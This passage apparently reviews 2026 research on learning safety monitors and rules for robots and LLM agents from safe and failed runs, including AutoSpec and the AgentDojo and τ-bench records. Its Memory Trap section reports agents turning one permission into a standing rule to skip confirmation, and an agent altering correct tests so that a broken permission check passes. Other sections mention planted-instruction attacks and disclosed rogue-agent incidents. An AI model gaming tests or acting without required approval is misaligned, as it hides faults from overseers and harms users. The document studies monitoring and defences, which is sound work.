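Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

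| Filter | Block toppled or other failure | Task completed safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned from safe runs only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |

The combination had the fewest failures of the four, but it overrode far more actions than the other two filters put together. Some of those overrides prevented a failure. One likely reason for the increase is that a robot may be able to avoid either of two dangers but not both, so the tube for both can be larger than the two separate tubes combined. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter that learned only from safe runs also had a different world model, trained on less varied data.

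The limit ε strongly affects how well the filter recognises safe and unsafe states. In a test with a simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. Seo and colleagues used held-back safe runs to set ε so that only a small share of familiar runs would exceed it. The filter then recognised 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. When they raised ε by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. Lowering ε by the same amount reduced the figure for safe states to 85%, with almost no gain in safety.

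How the scores are combined also matters. *IMPACT* (2026) presents a detector for anomalies in time series. Its final score is the sum of two scores, the first of which already combines predictions about known and unseen kinds of anomaly. Adding scores may work well for ranking suspicious cases, but a low score from one part can partly cancel a high score from the other. Seo and colleagues take the minimum instead, so either part can trigger an intervention on its own, which suits safety better.

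An engineer can make false alarms less disruptive by varying the response. Alarms from the separating rule can stop the run immediately if the rule comes from well-understood failures. Alarms from the tight limit can pause the run for review, and each approved run loosens the limit. If 2% of 10,000 familiar runs a day exceed the limit, about 200 will need review. The 2% applies only while runs resemble those used to set the limit, so an update that changes how the script normally works could trigger a pause on almost every run.

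## What failure records have added for language-model agents

An AI agent's run is mostly a sequence of tool calls, which the software around the agent usually records. People also label many runs as they work, for instance by rejecting a command the agent asks permission to run. In 2026 several groups of researchers used such records to improve agents' safety rules or written instructions. None of them compared a safety rule learned from acceptable runs alone with one learned from the same runs plus failures, so their results don't directly show what failures add to a learned safety rule.

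### Repairing an expert's rules

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that an expert has written. Each rule combines predicates, which are yes/no tests on a single step, such as whether it deletes files or brings a robot close to a stove. If any rule fires on any step, the monitor counts the whole run as unsafe. Reviewers label whole runs, so they don't have to find the step that went wrong.

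The two kinds of mistake call for opposite repairs. If the rules flag an acceptable run, AutoSpec can narrow them by adding a condition or an exception. If they let a failed run through, it can drop a condition or add a new rule. It works in rounds:

1. Apply the current rules to all the labelled runs, and collect the false alarms and the missed violations.
2. Use a logic solver to find the smallest combination of predicates that holds in every missed violation and in no false alarm.
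3. Turn those predicates into candidate edits. Some candidates bundle several edits, because catching one more violation can cause new false alarms.
4. Score every candidate on all the labelled runs and keep the best one. Stop if it is no better than the current rules, and otherwise return to step 1.

The main score is F1. If the rules catch c violations, miss m and raise f false alarms, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m).

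AutoSpec scores candidates by F1, which counts a missed violation and a false alarm equally. When two candidates have the same F1, AutoSpec picks the one with higher precision, meaning that a larger share of its alarms are correct. That candidate raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations, which is an odd choice for a safety rule.

The paper's example has ten unsafe runs, 15 safe ones and a single rule that flags every network call. In the first round, AutoSpec finds that the rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, the standard tool for installing software. It makes package managers an exception, and precision rises to 0.75. In the second round it finds an unsafe script that the rule missed. The script sends credentials out through a separate process, so the network-call predicate never holds. AutoSpec adds a rule for reading credentials and contacting an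 external host, and the monitor now flags a run if

(network call ∧ ¬package manager) ∨ (reads credentials ∧ external host).

The safe runs led to the exception. The new rule came from the failed run, which was the only one in the data to show that a script could reach the network some other way.

Taken literally, however, the new rule misses the script that prompted it. By the paper's definitions, a rule fires only if all its predicates hold at the same step, but the example script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another. A predicate that looks back, such as "this run has already read credentials", would fix this, and Ma and colleagues point out that predicates can encode history. But someone has to write such a predicate first. AutoSpec could learn the maintenance script's backup rule only if its library already had a test for an earlier backup.

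Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents that execute Python code, 91 of them unsafe, and on 100 runs of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe.

| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false alarms / missed | Robots: F1 | Robots: false alarms / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec without the logic solver | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
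| Language model shown five runs of each kind | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The expert's rules were too strict for code and too loose for robots, so AutoSpec improved them in different ways. For code, almost all of the gain came from removing false alarms, which safe runs reveal. For robots, the gain came from catching 32 more violations, and only failed runs could have revealed that the old rules missed them.

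### Whether the test runs were new

Ma and colleagues describe these scores as results on runs that the learner had not used, but the robot counts make this hard to believe. The expert's rules missed 35 unsafe runs and caught 32.7% of them (a recall of 0.327). The test must therefore have included 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe robot run in the data set, leaving none to learn from. AutoSpec's scores on its own training runs also end at exactly 0.980 and 0.933. The table most likely shows how well AutoSpec fitted runs it had already used.

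The code results have a different inconsistency. AutoSpec's figures imply 48 unsafe test runs and the other four methods' figures imply 38, so the methods can't all have been given the same test.

The scores are more believable in a separate experiment, where AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%. Its F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. On the robot runs, it caught 89% of the unsafe ones, and a fifth of its alarms were false. If the expert's rules did about as badly on these runs as in the table, that would still be a large improvement, but the test included only 30 robot runs.

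The code data may also be too easy. A language model wrote the safe scripts, with instructions to imitate the unsafe categories without triggering security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from predicates of this kind, so the instructions could have accidentally given it an easy way to tell safe scripts from unsafe ones. Ma and colleagues see the imitation as a deliberate test for false alarms, and the expert's 31 false alarms suggest that the safe scripts were not trivially different from the unsafe ones.

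Every condition in the study includes unsafe labels. The language model and the version without the logic solver also learn from both kinds of run. AutoSpec couldn't work without unsafe labels, because if it learned only from false alarms, nothing in the data would favor keeping any rule. The study shows that labelled runs can repair an expert's rules, but not how much of the repair depended on the failures.

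### Separate automata for successes and failures

Cho and colleagues built automata from a mix of agents' successful and failed runs. They also built separate automata for each group, which helps to show when the order of steps can distinguish a failure from a success.

| Data | States, successes | States, failures | Transitions, successes | Transitions, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 9 | 25 | 16 | 60 |
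| tau2-bench (customer service) | same as failures | same as successes | same as failures | same as successes |

On SWE-agent, the success and failure automata share 20.6% of the distinct transitions found in either. That works out to 13 shared transitions, so 47 of the failure automaton's 60 transitions are missing from the success automaton. A rule forbidding those 47 would appear to separate failed runs from successful ones very well.

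The failure automaton might be much less useful than it looks. SWE-agent failed in 84.3% of its 2,000 runs, so the success automaton comes from about 314 runs and the failure automaton from about 1,686. The failed runs were also 29 steps longer on average. More and longer runs will contain more rare steps, even if those steps are unrelated to failure. All 16 states that appear only in the failure automaton come from rare forms of tool output. Cho and colleagues also found that the probabilities of the next step hardly differed between successful and failed runs on this data set. Rebuilding the failure automaton from 314 failed runs of similar length to the successful ones would show how much of the difference between the automata remains once the number and length of runs are matched.

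On tau2-bench, the successful and failed runs contain the same pairs of consecutive steps, so any rule about which step may directly follow which would have to forbid something that successful runs do in order to reject a failed run. The runs differ in how often each transition occurs. Cho and colleagues ranked runs by risk and measured the probability that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the airline tasks, ranking runs by their length and variety gave 0.625, and adding features that compare transitions in successes and failures raised this to 0.777. Such a ranking can help a reviewer decide which runs to read first, but it doesn't identify a particular step for a monitor to block.

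Acceptable and failed runs can produce identical automata even when a structural rule separates them, because each state in these automata records only the latest step. Suppose the maintenance script's acceptable runs include several copies of "r b d" and "b r d". A run may then start with a read, and a delete may directly follow a read, so the success automaton allows the violation "r d". The three-state automaton for the backup rule forbids it because its states record whether a backup has happened. A structural rule can separate the groups only if failures contain an order of events that never occurs in acceptable runs and the automaton's states record enough history to detect it.

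In most of these data sets, "failure" means that the agent didn't complete its task, which need not break any safety rule. The exception is ATBench, a set of 1,000 runs with safety labels. A classifier that used the automaton's features reached 0.894 on the ranking measure there, and it had also learned from both safe and unsafe runs. A high failure rate can inflate a monitor's score. One simple monitor that flagged SWE-agent runs for looping had an F1 of 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

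In one experiment, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from all the runs and another from only the successful ones. They then had a language model predict the agent's next step from a description of each automaton. Its predictions were correct 52.2% of the time with the automaton built from all the runs and 50.3% with the one built from successes. The small difference may only reflect the smaller number of successful runs, and predicting an agent's next step is different from judging whether that step is safe.

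### Advice written with and without failure records

AutoSpec's rules run outside the agent's language model, so they can block a step regardless of the model's output. Other methods turn failures into written advice and add it to the model's instructions. The model can misread this advice or apply it in the wrong place. If the agent doesn't improve, the advice may have captured nothing useful from the failures, or the model may not have followed good advice.

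In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) designed a control that separates the value of failure records from the value of trial and error. Their agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model whose weights stayed fixed. A larger model read the agent's failures on customer-service tasks and wrote short lessons of the form "when this happens, do that". The larger model then tested these lessons on development cases and kept the versions that scored better.

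Trying different versions of the notes and keeping the best can help even if the writer is never shown a failure. The control therefore kept the same writer, prompts, selection procedure and budget limits, but replaced the records of the agent's attempts with a fixed sentence. The writer still received the score for each version of its notes. Mitra and Saluja then tested the agent on 2,997 isolated decisions, such as whether to change a customer's address or ask a question first.

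| Notes given to the agent | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
| Written without failure records | 76.8% |
| Written with failure records | 80.9% |

The failure records added 4.0 percentage points before rounding (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 5.7), slightly less than the 5-point gain Mitra and Saluja had decided in advance would be worthwhile. Without the control, they would have credited the failure records with the whole 10.5-point improvement over no notes, although about 60% of it came from trial and error.

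Even the 4 points don't show that the failures revealed an unknown rule, because the task descriptions had given both writers the target rules. The records helped the writer phrase a known rule so that a small model would follow it. That is useful for someone who already has a rulebook, but inferring a safety rule is a different problem.

The gain didn't carry over to full conversations. Over 114 tasks with four attempts each, the agent succeeded 82.9% of the time without notes and 81.6% with the failure-based notes. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 3.3, so a modest benefit is still possible. The notes did stop the agent from changing an order's items before its address, which it did in six conversations without them. But six conversations out of 456 are too few to move the overall score much.

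Mitra and Saluja also switched single lessons on and off at random to see which helped. Two of 12 customer-service lessons passed their screening test. One of those was to change the address first, and the control writer had produced almost the same lesson without reading any failures. Four others were to ask or confirm again, and each made at least one kind of decision worse. So a lesson drawn from a failure can be too strict, as a learned rule can.

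On a second benchmark, which tests the use of software tools, none of the eight lessons from the agent's records passed. The agent scored 4.5 points higher with a neutral note, which only told it that it could call the available functions, than with no note. It also scored higher with the neutral note than with either set of lessons. Reviewers judged 146 of the 240 test items defective, so the exact figures mean little. The result is still a good reason to compare learned advice with both a neutral note and no note.

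The control removed all the records instead of replacing the failures with successes, so it can't show whether a writer learns more from failures than from the same number of successful runs.

### Advice learned in text games

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tested separately whether an agent can follow good advice and whether a learner can produce it. Their agents were two small models (7 billion parameters each) playing eight types of text game. People wrote one set of rules, and the models wrote the others from their own training runs. The table compares each set with the original instructions.

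| Source of the rules | Change in success rate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | +5.0 | 1.9 to 9.4 |
| Step-by-step records of runs | −1.9 | −5.6 to 1.9 |
| Two actions tried from the same state | −1.3 | −3.8 to 0.0 |
| Repeated search with a tool called GEPA | +1.3 | −3.1 to 5.6 |

The agents were able to use good advice, but none of the learned rules reliably helped. The people who wrote the human rules had an advantage because they knew which type of game each rule was for. Their rules had at most 38 words and the learner could use up to 80, so the length limit doesn't explain the difference.

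The third row is the most relevant to negative examples. Two runs that reach the same state and then differ in one action form a near miss if only one of them succeeds. Ray and Goyal found 19 near misses, which the learner turned into seven valid rules. A selection test accepted three of these rules, including one that reduced success on one type of game from 5 in 20 to 1 in 20. The test also rejected a rule that would have helped slightly.

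A near miss shows which action was better in one situation, but a rule also has to define the other situations in which that action is right. The models were bad at defining them. Ray and Goyal read 32 of the rules learned in the records experiment and judged only seven to be usable strategies with a recognisable trigger. One of the bad rules was to take a coin whenever a south door was open, even if no coin was visible. AutoSpec has some protection against such mistakes because it can only use predicates from a fixed library and checks every edit against all the labelled runs.

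These models were small by 2026 standards, and they both wrote and followed the rules. A stronger model might write better rules, as the larger one in Mitra and Saluja's study perhaps did. The games also measured task success, so the results provide little direct evidence about safety.

### Learning from benign experience alone

An agent that learns only from acceptable sessions can learn advice that is far too permissive. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested this in *The Memory Trap* (2026), using agents that keep notes between sessions. In the first session, the agent did a low-stakes coding chore, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. Twenty chores and six versions of the reply gave 120 combinations for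 each model.

In a new session, the agent faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment system. In 200 of them, inspecting the environment revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, the agent could find the problem by running a check itself. Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without first asking the user or running the check, whichever the task required. They compared agents that had no memory, the full transcript of the earlier session, or their own notes.

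| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unsafe actions | Claude Opus 4.7, unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 1% | under 1% |
| The agent's own notes | 66% to 81% | 35% to 58% |

The ranges cover the different sets of tasks. With full transcripts, the rates for these two models ran from 10% to 60%, so part of the damage happened when the agent wrote the note. A typical note turned permission for one chore into a standing instruction not to ask, and raters found 93% of 599 notes broader than what the user had said. But the agents also overgeneralised from full transcripts, which record exactly what the user said and about which chore.

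These first sessions contained an explicit permission, so the agents weren't learning from successful behaviour alone. Another experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closer to that. In ten sessions, the agent correctly repaired outdated software tests without being told to change them. It then met 50 cases in which the test was correct and the software's safeguard was broken. In 82% of attempts with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The rate was 3% with no memory and under 1% with transcripts. In one case, a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's right to delete passed the altered test.

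Every earlier session fitted the rule "when a test fails, change the test", and more sessions of the same kind could not have refuted it. A labelled failure could have refuted it, such as a session where a reviewer rejected a change to a correct test. The study doesn't include that condition, so it shows the problem negative examples are supposed to solve but not whether they solve it. A note that kept its original scope might work as well. It would say that the agent may skip confirmation when it deletes old to-do files, which is a tight rule in the sense used earlier.

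### Where labelled runs come from

Several agent benchmarks publish recorded runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed some of these runs through a monitor and checked what the records contain.

| Collection | Recorded runs | Labels | User approval before the risky step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | about 36,700 | whether a planted instruction succeeded, and whether the user's task did | 0% |
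| STAC | 483 | all are attacks | 0.6% |
| R-Judge | 571 | 301 unsafe, 270 safe | 0.4% contain an approval at any point |
| τ-bench | 1,980 | task success only | 52.5% |

The property in the last column limits which rules a learner can find. "No delete without the user's approval" has the same form as the backup rule, but an AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can never approve anything the agent proposes. On these runs, the rule has the same effect as "never delete". Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of this kind by hand. On GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of ordinary runs.

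In τ-bench, users often approve a change before the agent makes it, but the runs have no labels for attacks. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most valuable addition would be a collection that combines τ-bench's style of conversation with AgentDojo's labels. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge lack real timestamps, so nobody could use them to learn a rule with a deadline in minutes or hours.

Ordinary safe runs can be scarce in these collections. For GPT-4o, AgentDojo has 1,931 runs in which an attack succeeded, 4,749 in which it failed, and only 123 usable runs without an attack. Some of the failed attacks might make good near misses, but the label records only whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, so someone would have to check that the agent did nothing else wrong.

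The failures in AgentDojo and STAC come from attacks that researchers designed, but agents in use also fail without an attacker. OpenAI began to publish such cases in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing an internal process for raising safety issues. These six incidents were the first released under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. It had rated two of the newest ones critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they occurred, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

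Nineteen cases are valuable to a person writing rules but very few for a learner, since the sample-size bound for missing at most a tenth of failures was 176. A learner would also need each case as a full sequence of tool calls, with similar acceptable runs for comparison. Delay in discovering failures is another problem, because if a company treats every run without a complaint as acceptable, the learned rule has to allow a failure until someone finds it.

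### An experiment that would isolate the failures

Researchers could let agents work in disposable copies of a mailbox and a file system, with simulated users who can approve or refuse each proposal. People who know the hazards would label the runs. One learner, with one library of predicates and no expert rules to start from, would then receive four different sets of data:

- 200 safe runs
- the same 200 and 50 more safe runs
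- the same 200 and 50 failed runs, labelled as failures
- the same 200 and those 50 failed runs without labels

The second set shows what extra data is worth, and the fourth shows what the learner gains from seeing unfamiliar behaviour without being told that it is bad. In Mitra and Saluja's control, the writer read no failures but still received scores on development cases with known answers. To avoid similar feedback in this experiment, a learner that is supposed to have only safe runs must not choose its size limit or predicates by checking them against failures.

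Each learner would produce rules at several levels of strictness, so that researchers could compare how many violations the learners miss at the same false-alarm rate. The test runs would include the hazards in the 50 failures, hazards absent from all the data, and ordinary work by an updated version of the agent. If the labelled failures reduced missed violations more than both the extra safe runs and the unlabelled failures did, that would show that the labels themselves helped. If the labelled failures helped only with hazards already in the data, a company would still need tight limits or human review for other hazards.

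The researchers could then test each learned rule both as a monitor that blocks steps and as advice in the agent's instructions, comparing the advice with a neutral note of the same length. If a rule worked in the monitor but not as advice, that would show that the learner had found a useful rule but the agent had not followed it.
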